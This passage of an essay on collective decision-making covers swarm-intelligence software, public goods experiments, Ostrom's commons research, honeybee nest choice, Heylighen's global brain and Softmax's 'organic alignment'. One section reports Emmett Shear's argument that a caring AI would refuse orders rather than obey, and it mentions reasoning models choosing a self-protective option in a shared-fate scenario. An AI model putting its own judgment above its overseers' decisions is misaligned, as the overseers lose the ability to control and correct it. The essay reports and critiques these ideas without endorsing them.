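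### Could members gain by exaggerating?

The main question about swarms is also whether people would tell the truth. Pulling hard takes only attention, so B could pull for orange as if it were worth a dollar. Unlike the pivot mechanism, a swarm doesn't charge B for A's resulting loss.

Gibbard's proof applies here too, because it covers every procedure in which people's actions determine one of three or more outcomes without chance or a dictator. Under any such procedure, someone's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do, so people can have reason to act tactically. The proof doesn't cover the pivot mechanism, because it assumes that people may have any preferences about the outcomes, while the mechanism adds payments that everyone prefers to keep small.

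How much a tactical participant could gain depends on the software, which is proprietary. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (2022), Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues write that the algorithm takes into account how strongly people hold their views and whether they change their minds. If consistency increases a person's weight, the software would give more influence to people who refuse to change their minds, whether or not they have more at stake.

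Research on other kinds of groups suggests that this is a real danger. In a computer model in *Link updating strategies influence consensus decisions* (2023), making one side more stubborn shifted the outcome in its favor, and when both sides were very stubborn the group never agreed. *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks* (Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 156 seven-person networks, each containing two people with a financial reason to prefer opposite options. The one with more connections was more likely to win. But being stubborn or well connected doesn't mean that someone would benefit more from getting their way.

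The fruit experiment couldn't have revealed much about exaggeration, because the participants had only cents at stake and didn't know each other's payouts. Researchers could test whether the 82% holds up by raising the stakes, explaining how the software weights people and letting the same groups play many rounds.

### Other tests of human swarms

*Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a test with real conflicts. Groups ranked divisive policy issues by majority vote, by Borda count and as a swarm. Participants found the swarm's ranking 9.6% more satisfactory than the majority-vote ranking, and non-participants found it 6.5% more satisfactory. The British innovation foundation Nesta, summarising what appears to be the same experiment on politically polarised British voters, reports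 that people were about equally satisfied with the swarm and the Borda count.

This finding is awkward for the company. The Borda count, a tally of ranked ballots that can be done by hand, came last in the fruit experiment, but it did about as well as the swarm when people had real opinions instead of assigned payouts.

In most other tests, everyone wants the same thing, the right answer. Shah and colleagues, all at the University of California, San Francisco, asked three radiologists to look for damage in 36 knee scans, first alone and later as a swarm. The majority vote correctly cleared only 2 of the 15 healthy knees, while the swarm cleared 8. But the swarm missed 2 of the 21 damaged knees, and the majority vote missed none. This test is more independent than most, but it is very small, and the radiologists had already read the scans before they swarmed.

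In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) tested 13 radiologists on 50 chest X-rays. Swarms were right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a majority vote and 76% for the average individual. In the book chapter *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) says this work reduced errors by 33% compared with "traditional methods". By these figures, swarms made 33% fewer errors than the average individual, but 20% fewer than a majority vote.

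Two further studies found that people can work well together in real time when they share a goal. In a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Magoulas used the company's platform and found that people who could see each other's estimates as they moved a slider ended up more accurate than the average of separate estimates. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (2026), groups of seven to ten people looked for the best of four options. They agreed in time in 469 of 554 trials and chose the best option in 88% of those. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment with conflicting payouts, which is the most relevant one here.

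### Conversational swarms

The puck-and-magnet method works only when someone has already listed the possible answers, so since 2023 the company has developed conversational swarms, in which large groups discuss a question. According to Rosenberg's chapter, conversation works best among about four to seven people, because in larger groups everyone gets less time to speak and the discussion turns into a series of monologues. The software therefore divides a large group into many small chat rooms, where people discuss the question at the same time.

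A language model in each room follows the discussion and passes the main points to other rooms. There, another copy of the model presents them as if it were a participant. This lets a good argument spread from room to room. The models are supposed to pass on only what people have said. Other software estimates from the chat how strongly people support each answer and calculates the group's choice.

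In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. To form the conversational swarm, software divided them into 47 rooms and gave them four minutes. The jar held 659 gumballs. The swarm was off by 82, or 12%, while the average of separate survey answers was off by 25%, GPT-4 by 42% and the average individual by 55%.

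This was one question about one jar, so the swarm could have beaten the survey average by luck. The reported significance test compares the swarm with individuals, who are much easier to beat than the average. The survey average is also a mean, and a few wild guesses can distort a mean more than a median, which Galton used.

A more convincing result comes from *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), which gave groups of about 35 people a test of visual puzzles often used to measure IQ. The groups answered 80.5% correctly, compared with 45.7% for people working alone and 64.1% for a simulated vote among them. Someone who spots the pattern in such a puzzle can often show the others in conversation why it is right. When people disagree because their interests conflict, there may be no way to show that one answer is right.

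In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups picked fantasy football players for 11 weeks. The swarms did better than the most popular individual choices and better than 66% of individuals, which is still short of Rosenberg's stated goal of outperforming every participant.

Newer studies have mostly used similar tasks. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to brainstorming. Anita Woolley, who led the original work on the collective intelligence factor, is a co-author. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted basketball results against the bookmakers' point spread. They were right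 on 62% of 50 games, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 17. Accuracy was 68% after the researchers excluded the 12 forecasts with the least conversation, but dropping a quarter of the data in this way makes a good result easier to find.

In November 2026, Schumann, Bader and colleagues tested AI agents that search the internet for facts during a team's discussion, in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. Small teams with an agent picked the winners of baseball games 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for teams without one. The agents didn't help teams predict the total number of runs. All of these forecasting tasks have a right answer that everyone wants to find, so they can't show whether conversational swarms treat people with opposed interests well.

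### A superintelligence made of people

Rosenberg argues more broadly that swarms offer a safer path to superintelligence. In a guest post for VentureBeat, he writes that AI may soon exceed human abilities, and that nobody can predict whether companies' efforts to give their systems human values will work in the long term. He thinks connecting large numbers of people could create a superintelligence without that risk, because human values, morals and interests would be "inherent at every level". In a 2025 chapter, he adds that managers may start leaving important decisions to AI systems that seem to know more than the managers do. He argues that large groups of people and AI agents deliberating together could match those systems while keeping human values in the process.

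The argument holds only if large groups connected in this way can become superintelligent, their members bring human values, and the method of combining their contributions turns those values into decisions that serve people.

Most of the evidence concerns the first of these, and it is limited. Swarms have often beaten individuals and simple votes on puzzles, sports and medical images. None of these results comes close to collective superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A swarm's win over GPT-4 at counting gumballs in 2023 is weak evidence that people could keep up with the much stronger AI systems of 2026.

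The second claim is true but doesn't establish much, because human values include selfishness, loyalty to one's own side and indifference to strangers. A swarm of the price-fixing builders described earlier would have human values at every level.

The fruit experiment is the most direct evidence about how to combine people's contributions. Rosenberg and Willcox found that swarms often choose the option with the highest total payout when two sides disagree about a few cents. They didn't test whether swarms protect the losing side, resist exaggeration or consider people outside the group. A superintelligence with power over people's lives would have to do all three.

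Conversational swarms are also not human at every level, because language models select which points to carry between rooms and how forcefully to express them, and software determines how much support each answer has. If the models consistently left out one kind of argument, participants would have trouble noticing. In the gumball experiment, a language model was the only way for someone in one of the 47 rooms to learn what people in the other 46 thought.

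## Cooperation inside groups and rivalry between them

A group that has chosen a good plan still needs its members to carry it out. Suppose the ten farms in the irrigation cooperative vote to clear the silt from their canal. Each farmer will get the same water whether or not he helps. A farmer who stays home is free riding, which means taking a share of what a group produces without contributing to it. If all ten stay home, the canal silts up, even though each would rather have dug than gone without water.

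### The public goods game

Economists study this problem with the public goods game, which people play for real money. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, without seeing one another's choices, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who gave nothing. A player therefore earns:

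20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

If nobody gives anything, each player ends up with 20 tokens. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. But if three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others with 24 each.

Each token given to the project is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so players who care only about their own money should give nothing, whatever the others do. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a survey of 12 such experiments, in which people typically gave 40–60% of their tokens in the early rounds, but 73% gave nothing in the last one. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who will give if others do but hate being the only ones. If they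 have no way to discipline free riders, they can only respond by no longer giving themselves.

### Punishing free riders

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players saw after each round what the others in their group had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each penalty point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. The 112 players, all students, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

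In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without it. By the last round, the averages were 18.2 and 3.2. In groups reshuffled after every round, the average was 11.5 with punishment and 3.7 without it.

It is odd that anyone punished, because the punisher pays while the whole group benefits when a free rider reforms. People can therefore free ride on punishment just as they can on the project. In the reshuffled groups, the benefit went almost entirely to strangers. People still punished in extra sessions where no two players ever met twice. The motive seems to be anger. Fehr and Gächter asked other students to imagine giving 16 tokens and then running into a group member who had given 2. The median anger rating was 6 out of 7.

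It is less clear whether punishment benefits the members, because fines destroy money. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. The stable groups were ahead by the fourth round and finished about 20% ahead. The reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to get ahead and finished about 10% ahead.

The version used by Herrmann and colleagues shows why punishment takes so long to pay off. Each penalty point costs the punisher one token and the target three, so the group loses four. Each extra token that someone contributes gains the group only 0.6, so a penalty point must bring in almost seven extra tokens for the group to break even. The threat of punishment costs nothing when nobody has to carry it out, so punishment benefits groups most when they have almost stopped using it.

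The most thorough test so far is *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), by Alsobay, Rand and colleagues. They recruited 7,100 people to play 360 versions of the game, which varied in group size, number of rounds and a dozen other features. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. In a second wave of games, average earnings were 0.68 with punishment and 0.72 without it, a difference that might be due to chance.

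The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one version of the second wave, punishment reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. The price and severity of the fines hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to forecast the results. The academics did no better than the rest, and nobody beat a fairly simple statistical model. Groups that introduce fines because they seem like common sense are taking a bigger risk than they probably realise.

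### Punishing the generous

Players can also fine people who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment and compared how common it was among 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table shows eight of the cities, starting with those where it was rarest.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
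| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when there was no punishment, but with punishment the Boston students gave nearly twice as much as those in Muscat. Punishment clearly raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. Across all 16, contributions were lower where people punished generous members more.

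Revenge explains part of this. Players didn't know who had fined them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the big contributors, and players who had just been fined were more likely to fine contributors in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The same rule helped some groups and did nothing for others, but the cause is uncertain because the students in each city may not represent their country and these societies differ in many other ways.

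### Talking it over

Talking costs much less than fining people, and it often works better. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments on games like these and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that could talk cooperated more than about 84% of people in groups that couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Talking also helped large groups more than small ones.

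This is surprising if people are purely selfish, because a promise to contribute doesn't change the payoffs. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her coauthors Walker and Gardner tested how much promises and penalties each increase cooperation. Eight players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and the actual players put in even more.

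Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, that when players sharing a resource could meet and talk before making their private choices, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it. If the total came out too high, they scolded whoever had cheated, without knowing who it was. Fines without discussion made players use the resource better, but the fines cost more than the improvement was worth. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after paying the fines. Those groups had chosen to have fines, though, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

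Talking doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing a repeated two-player game. Some kinds of statement didn't increase cooperation, and letting players publicly commit to an action reduced it.

### Shared water, fish and forests

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will inevitably ruin it, because each herder gains from adding another animal while they all share the damage. Many officials concluded that governments had to take over shared resources or impose rules on their users.

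Ostrom and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies to see what users did. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had made their own rules about who could fish where and how. In Nepal, the researchers compared 229 irrigation systems, some run by farmers and some by the government. The farmers' systems tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair, after allowing for differences in terrain. Official protection of forests made no measurable difference to how densely trees grew, but forests were in better condition where the users kept watch.

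Rules from outside can even make things worse. In an experiment in Colombia, villagers who depended on local forests played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting. Players in five villages could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit, with a one in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty. The villagers who could talk harvested less than those under the limit.

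Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, and failed. There were too many of them, including 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. She found more general regularities in the systems that had lasted, which she called design principles:

- Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
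- Most of the people affected by the rules can help change them.
- The users, or people who answer to them, keep watch over the resource and over each other.
- Penalties start small and grow for repeat offenders.
- Users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation manage it together.

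Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that tested these principles and found them well supported. According to Ostrom, about two thirds of the studies in an earlier version of the review found that systems that lasted followed most of the principles and systems that failed didn't.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Villagers who already trust each other may find it easier both to make good rules and to look after a forest, and adopting the rules won't necessarily create the trust. Ostrom warned that many groups had tried and failed, and that neither local nor state control of resources was a universal cure. Her work still refutes Hardin's claim that ruin is inevitable. It also suggests that groups serve their members best when the members make the rules and can see whether others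 follow them.

### Voting to leave something behind

Sometimes a group's restraint benefits only people outside it. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had groups of five share a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow. People who showed restraint gave up half of what they could have taken and got nothing in return.

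When each person decided alone, 68% of people took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group survived the first, and none survived to the fourth. In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, the third highest of the five, and every pool survived to the end.

Median voting made such a difference because it allows a majority of cooperators to preserve the pool. Suppose that cooperators always take 10 units, everyone else takes 20, and each person is a cooperator with probability 0.68. If people decide alone, a single person taking 20 exhausts the pool, so it survives only when all five are cooperators, which has a probability of 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under median voting, it survives when at least three are cooperators, which has a probability of about 81%.

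Voting also changed people's choices, raising the share of cooperators to 88%. In the same calculation, that share gives a survival chance of about 99%. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured conditional cooperators because nobody could take more than anyone else in the group. A later study by Hauser found that neither the structure of the rule nor people's beliefs about others fully explained the effect of voting.

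The rule failed when it didn't bind everyone. In a further 20 games, three members had to accept the median of their own three votes while the other two could take what they liked. If the three voters take 10 each, the other two can safely take only 20 between them, so one greedy person can easily exhaust the pool. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five members, compared with 1.5% when it bound three. Voting also worked less well when members had to take less to preserve the pool. Each 10-unit cut in the safe limit lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

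A binding vote also can't save the pool if most voters are selfish, because the benefits of saving it go to outsiders. But in the four-player public goods game, a binding vote would work even among people who cared only about money. Nobody could free ride, so each player would choose between everyone getting 32 tokens and everyone getting 20.

Groff suggested on the EA Forum that the experiment is evidence that democracy helps those who can't vote, such as future generations and animals. It is some evidence, but each player had at most a dollar to lose, and voters who would give up 50 cents for strangers may not give up a tenth of their income.

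### Groups facing other groups

So far the players have been individuals deciding how to treat their own group. When groups interact with each other, they usually cooperate less than individuals would.

Psychologists often study rivalry between groups with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two sides earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in such games and found that groups generally competed more. They attributed this to fear, because people expect another group to be aggressive, and to greed, because people find it easier to grab more for themselves when fellow members support them. The difference was larger when interests clashed more severely, when members had to reach a joint decision,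 and when the two sides could communicate freely. Most of the early experiments used American students, but Takemura and Yuki (2007) found the same pattern in Japan.

Groups are also more self-interested in many other games. *Are Groups More Rational Than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews games about trust, bargaining and sharing. Groups came closer than individuals to what game theory predicts for rational players who care only about their own earnings. This can reflect either selfishness or better reasoning, which have different effects when players can earn more by cooperating.

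Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs and individuals play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. The pairs began by cooperating less but soon cooperated more than individuals did, because they talked the game over and realised that cooperating would earn them more. In *Teams Contribute More and Punish Less* (2013), Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues reported a similar result from a public goods game where each player was a small team. Groups seem better than individuals at working out what is in their interest, which makes them harsh opponents in a single encounter but sometimes better partners in repeated ones.

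A purer test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the other has no say. Cason and Mui (1997) found that teams gave away more than individuals, but Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2009) found that teams gave less, and that the most selfish member had the most influence on the team's decision. If that is typical, deciding by discussion can have the opposite effect to Hauser's median vote, which took power away from the greediest member.

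### Lying for each other

Cooperation also makes some kinds of cheating easier. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had one person roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each person received that many euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six. Pairs in the study reported a match almost five times as often, and about one and a half times as often as people who rolled and reported both numbers alone.

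Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) later combined studies of more than 10,000 people in *Collaborative Dishonesty*. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. They lied less when lying harmed a third party, so concern for outsiders restrained them somewhat.

Communication, which does the most for cooperation, also appears to be part of the problem. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, found that people became more dishonest after chatting in a group, even when their lies earned the others nothing. In these chats, people gave more arguments for lying than for telling the truth, and afterwards members thought honesty was less of a norm than they had before.

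### Who pays for the cooperation

The public goods game has no outsiders, so more cooperation among the players always means more total benefit. Suppose that each token contributed to the project also took one token from people outside the group. If all four players contributed everything, they would gain a total of 48 tokens, while the outsiders would lose 80. Fines, discussion and a binding vote would all increase the harm to outsiders by helping the players cooperate, and a free rider would reduce it by contributing less.

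Even the successful groups Ostrom describes exclude some people, since her first principle requires users to know who may not use the resource. Exclusion may be necessary to preserve a fishery, but it can harm a hungry family from the next village.

People don't usually set out to harm outsiders. In a 2008 experiment, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv let members of two rival groups give money to either of two funds. Both funds helped the giver's own group, but one also hurt the other group. People gave almost entirely to the harmless fund, and talking within the group led them to give more to it without making them more hostile. But groups often have no harmless way to get what they want. The price-fixing builders described earlier, for example, can't raise their incomes without making houses more expensive.

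When builders agree to fix prices, a member who secretly charges less is free riding, because he relies on the others to keep prices high while he takes their customers. But house buyers get a fairer price from him than from the rest of the group. To protect buyers, competition authorities in the United States and Europe try to make cartels harder to hold together by offering immunity from fines to the first member that confesses.

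## Shared fate as a source of common goals

A cartel is easy to break up because each builder can save himself by betraying the others. The cells of a body rarely have that option, because the genes in a liver, muscle or skin cell reach the next generation only if the whole body has children. When the parts of something succeed or fail together, biologists expect them to evolve to act for the whole. Some think the same could happen to people and AI systems that depend on one another.

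### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping others at one's own expense. A gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a relative raises three more. If the relative is a full sister, r × b is 1.5, which is greater than c, so a gene for helping spreads, but if the relative is a cousin, r × b is 0.375 and the gene dies out.

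The cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, so their genetic relatedness (r) is close to 1. Natural selection therefore favours almost anything a cell does that helps the body more than it harms the cell, even if it kills the cell.

### Selection between groups

Cooperation can also evolve when groups compete. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. An animal's number of offspring is one plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates.

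| Group | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per selfish animal | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 192 of 244 (79%) |
| Second | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | – | – | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Selfish animals do better than cooperators within both groups, but cooperators increase overall because the group with more of them grows faster. If the groups never broke up, selfish animals would eventually take over each one. Cooperators can keep increasing only if the groups keep breaking up and forming new ones that again differ in how cooperative they are.

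The condition for cooperation to spread looks much like Hamilton's rule:

share of variation that lies between groups × benefit to the group > cost

In this example, 36% of the variation in cooperation lies between the groups, and 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, well above 0.2. If both groups were half cooperators, the share would be zero and selfishness would spread. If one group were all cooperators and the other all selfish, the share would be 1, and no animal could outbreed the others in its own group. Many biologists regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of doing the same calculation, though they still argue about which is more useful.

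### How honeybees choose a home

The biologist Thomas Seeley spent decades studying how honeybees choose a new home, a group decision in which the members' interests are almost the same (*Honeybee Democracy*, 2010). When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with about 10,000 workers, who hang in a cluster from a branch. They need a new home within days, and most new colonies die in their first winter even when they choose carefully.

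A few hundred scouts search for hollow trees. A scout who finds one inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle shows the distance. The better the site, the more times she repeats the dance. Other scouts follow her directions, but they inspect the site themselves before they dance for it.

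Each time a scout returns from the site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. If an excellent site gets 90 circuits after the first trip, it gets 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total. A mediocre site that starts at 30 gets only 45. A threefold difference in the first dance therefore becomes a sevenfold difference in total circuits. Scouts also eventually stop dancing for a losing site.

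A swarm could still deadlock between two equally good sites. In a 2012 experiment, Seeley and his colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts that visited each. Scouts from one box butted their heads against bees dancing for the other and gave a short beep, which made the dancers more likely to stop. In a mathematical model, these stop signals let a swarm choose one site even when the two were equally good.

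The swarm can choose a site before all the scouts agree. Once a scout meets roughly 20 to 30 others at a site, she returns to the cluster and makes a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Then the swarm takes off. Waiting for more scouts would reduce mistakes, but it would leave the swarm exposed on the branch for longer.

On an island with few natural nest sites, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave five honeybee swarms a choice of one good nest box and four mediocre ones. Four of the five swarms chose the good one. Christian List, Christian Elsholtz and Seeley modeled this kind of choice on a computer in *Independence and Interdependence in Collective Decision Making* (2009). The simulated swarms chose well when scouts followed each other's directions to a site but judged it for themselves, while mistakes spread when scouts copied each other's judgments.

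### Why the bees agree

A honeybee scout gains nothing by exaggerating the quality of a nest site, because she will live wherever the swarm goes, and if the site is bad she will die with the rest. A dissenting minority can't leave to start its own colony either, because the swarm has only one queen. People who design software modelled on bees can copy the dances scouts use to advertise sites more easily than they can copy this shared fate.

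Family ties explain less of the bees' agreement than one might expect. Because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 3/4, but those with different fathers have only 1/4. A queen mates with about a dozen males. If each fathers the same number of workers, the average relatedness between workers is about 0.29, not much more than between human half-siblings.

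Workers can also lay eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.15 to another worker's sons. So she would gain most from laying eggs herself, but she also gains from stopping other workers from laying. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher found in 1989 that workers quickly eat almost all the eggs that other workers lay but spare many of the queen's.

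Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies* (2006). Fewer workers laid eggs in species where the queen or other workers were more effective at destroying worker-laid eggs. Higher relatedness did not reduce egg-laying, and if anything, more workers laid eggs in the more closely related colonies. If a honeybee queen dies and the workers can't raise another, many of them begin laying eggs, and the colony spends its last weeks producing males. Cooperation in the hive therefore depends on both a shared queen and a good deal of enforcement.

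### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, applies the idea of shared fate to the whole planet. In a passage collected by organism.earth, he writes that people have become so interdependent that they form a single superorganism, an organism whose parts are organisms. He calls its nervous system the global brain, a network of people and machines linked by the internet.

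In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen describes how this brain would learn. People and devices pass one another "challenges", meaning problems, questions and opportunities. Each link between them has a weight that rises whenever they benefit from the challenges passed along it, and unproductive links disappear. If a nurse asks a distant specialist about a rare rash and the exchange helps them both, their link grows stronger. He expects billions of such adjustments to increase coordination and reduce conflict.

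*Return to Eden* (Heylighen, 2013) predicts that within a few decades this process will produce an intelligence that is, for practical purposes, omniscient, omnipresent, omnipotent and "omnibenevolent" (seeking the greatest happiness for the greatest number).

A link can benefit the two agents it connects while harming a third, which is a problem for this argument. Suppose a factory and its customer each gain $3 from every delivery, while pollution from the factory costs a village $10. Each delivery makes people $4 worse off in total, but the link grows stronger because both agents using it gain. To aim at the greatest happiness, the rule would have to count the village's loss too. The rule might also leave out people with little to offer. If helpers must benefit for a link to last, someone who is poor and bedridden will have few strong links, even if help would greatly improve their life.

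Heylighen himself warns of "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality. His learning rule could help them spread, since someone who enjoys a conspiracy theory and a website that profits from it both benefit in the short run. He also warns of failures that cascade through tightly connected systems, of people losing abilities by living passively, and of a conservative backlash against rapid change. Among other precautions, he recommends a "global immune system".

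Heylighen's chapter appeared in a book co-edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In the same book, *Dialogue 11.1* (2015) raises a different doubt. A commentator there finds a benevolent global brain plausible, but says that a paper on the subject doesn't give a strong argument that it is particularly likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain could develop.

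Heylighen (2007) is more cautious about human nature than his utopia suggests. *The Global Superorganism* calls people "genetically ambivalent" about social systems, and compares society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone, rather than to an ant nest. Heylighen nevertheless predicted a global consensus about values over the following decades, but there is little sign of one nearly twenty years later.

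### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, now runs Softmax, a company that wants to produce shared goals deliberately. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as interdependent individuals taking on the flourishing of the whole group as a goal of their own. Its examples are cells forming bodies, animals forming packs and people forming societies.

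Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. It fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI grows smarter than whoever controls it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, Shear adds that perfect obedience would be dangerous too, because people's wishes aren't wise enough for immense power. An AI that really cared about others would refuse a terrible order, as a decent person would. He compares alignment to family life, where people never finish working out what they owe each other.

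The company plans to train AI agents in simulated worlds where they must cooperate, compete, form teams and break them up. Shear wants to cover every kind of social situation, much as language models learn from nearly every kind of text, and then refine the agents for particular uses. Small groups that succeed would act as the members of larger groups. He hopes that repeating this several times will produce agents that can join groups with people.

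It's unclear why agents trained in this way would come to care about the group, rather than just learn that cooperation is usually rewarded. Shear guesses that agents care more about situations that are more closely linked to survival or, for AI systems, to reward. If so, an agent might stop caring about the group when cooperation no longer brings a reward. In the same conversation, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind shared Shear's distrust of fixed lists of values but wasn't sure what the alternative would look like in a real AI system.

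Even agents that cared about each other might not care about people. Softmax's *Who we are* bases the company's work on the claim that agents able to stay aligned with one another will also stay aligned with people. But wolves in a pack cooperate with each other and still hunt deer. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, Shear observes that once humans had language and took over the planet, other species had better hope they were part of what humans liked. Softmax would therefore have to show both that its agents form groups and that they include people in them.

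Softmax has published little that could settle the matter. *Essays and research*, its list of its writing up to October 2026, contains essays and reading recommendations but no experimental papers. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes online leagues the company was running in November 2026, where people and their coding agents play multiplayer games and climb the rankings. It says that skills such as cooperation and negotiation will carry over to the real world. They may, but a good negotiator doesn't necessarily want the other side to do well, and a ranking rewards players for getting ahead of each other.

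The closest thing to data is an informal comparison in Agarwal's (2026) essay *Red Button, Blue Button*. In its scenario, everyone has to press one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, but otherwise only those who pressed red live. AI models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red, which is always safe for the person pressing it. Agarwal warns that small changes in wording can change the answers. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for the hope that smarter agents will be better at sharing a fate, because pressing red opts out of it.

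### Cancer

Cancer is the obvious objection to any argument from the harmony of cells, and Patrick McKenzie, the host of *Complex Systems*, raised it with Shear. When a mutation makes a cell divide faster, its descendants outnumber its neighbours', and further mutations can make them divide faster still. This is selection within a group, as in the table above, but inside one body. The tumour usually dies with its host, but it grows anyway because selection favours the cells that multiply faster now, whatever happens later.

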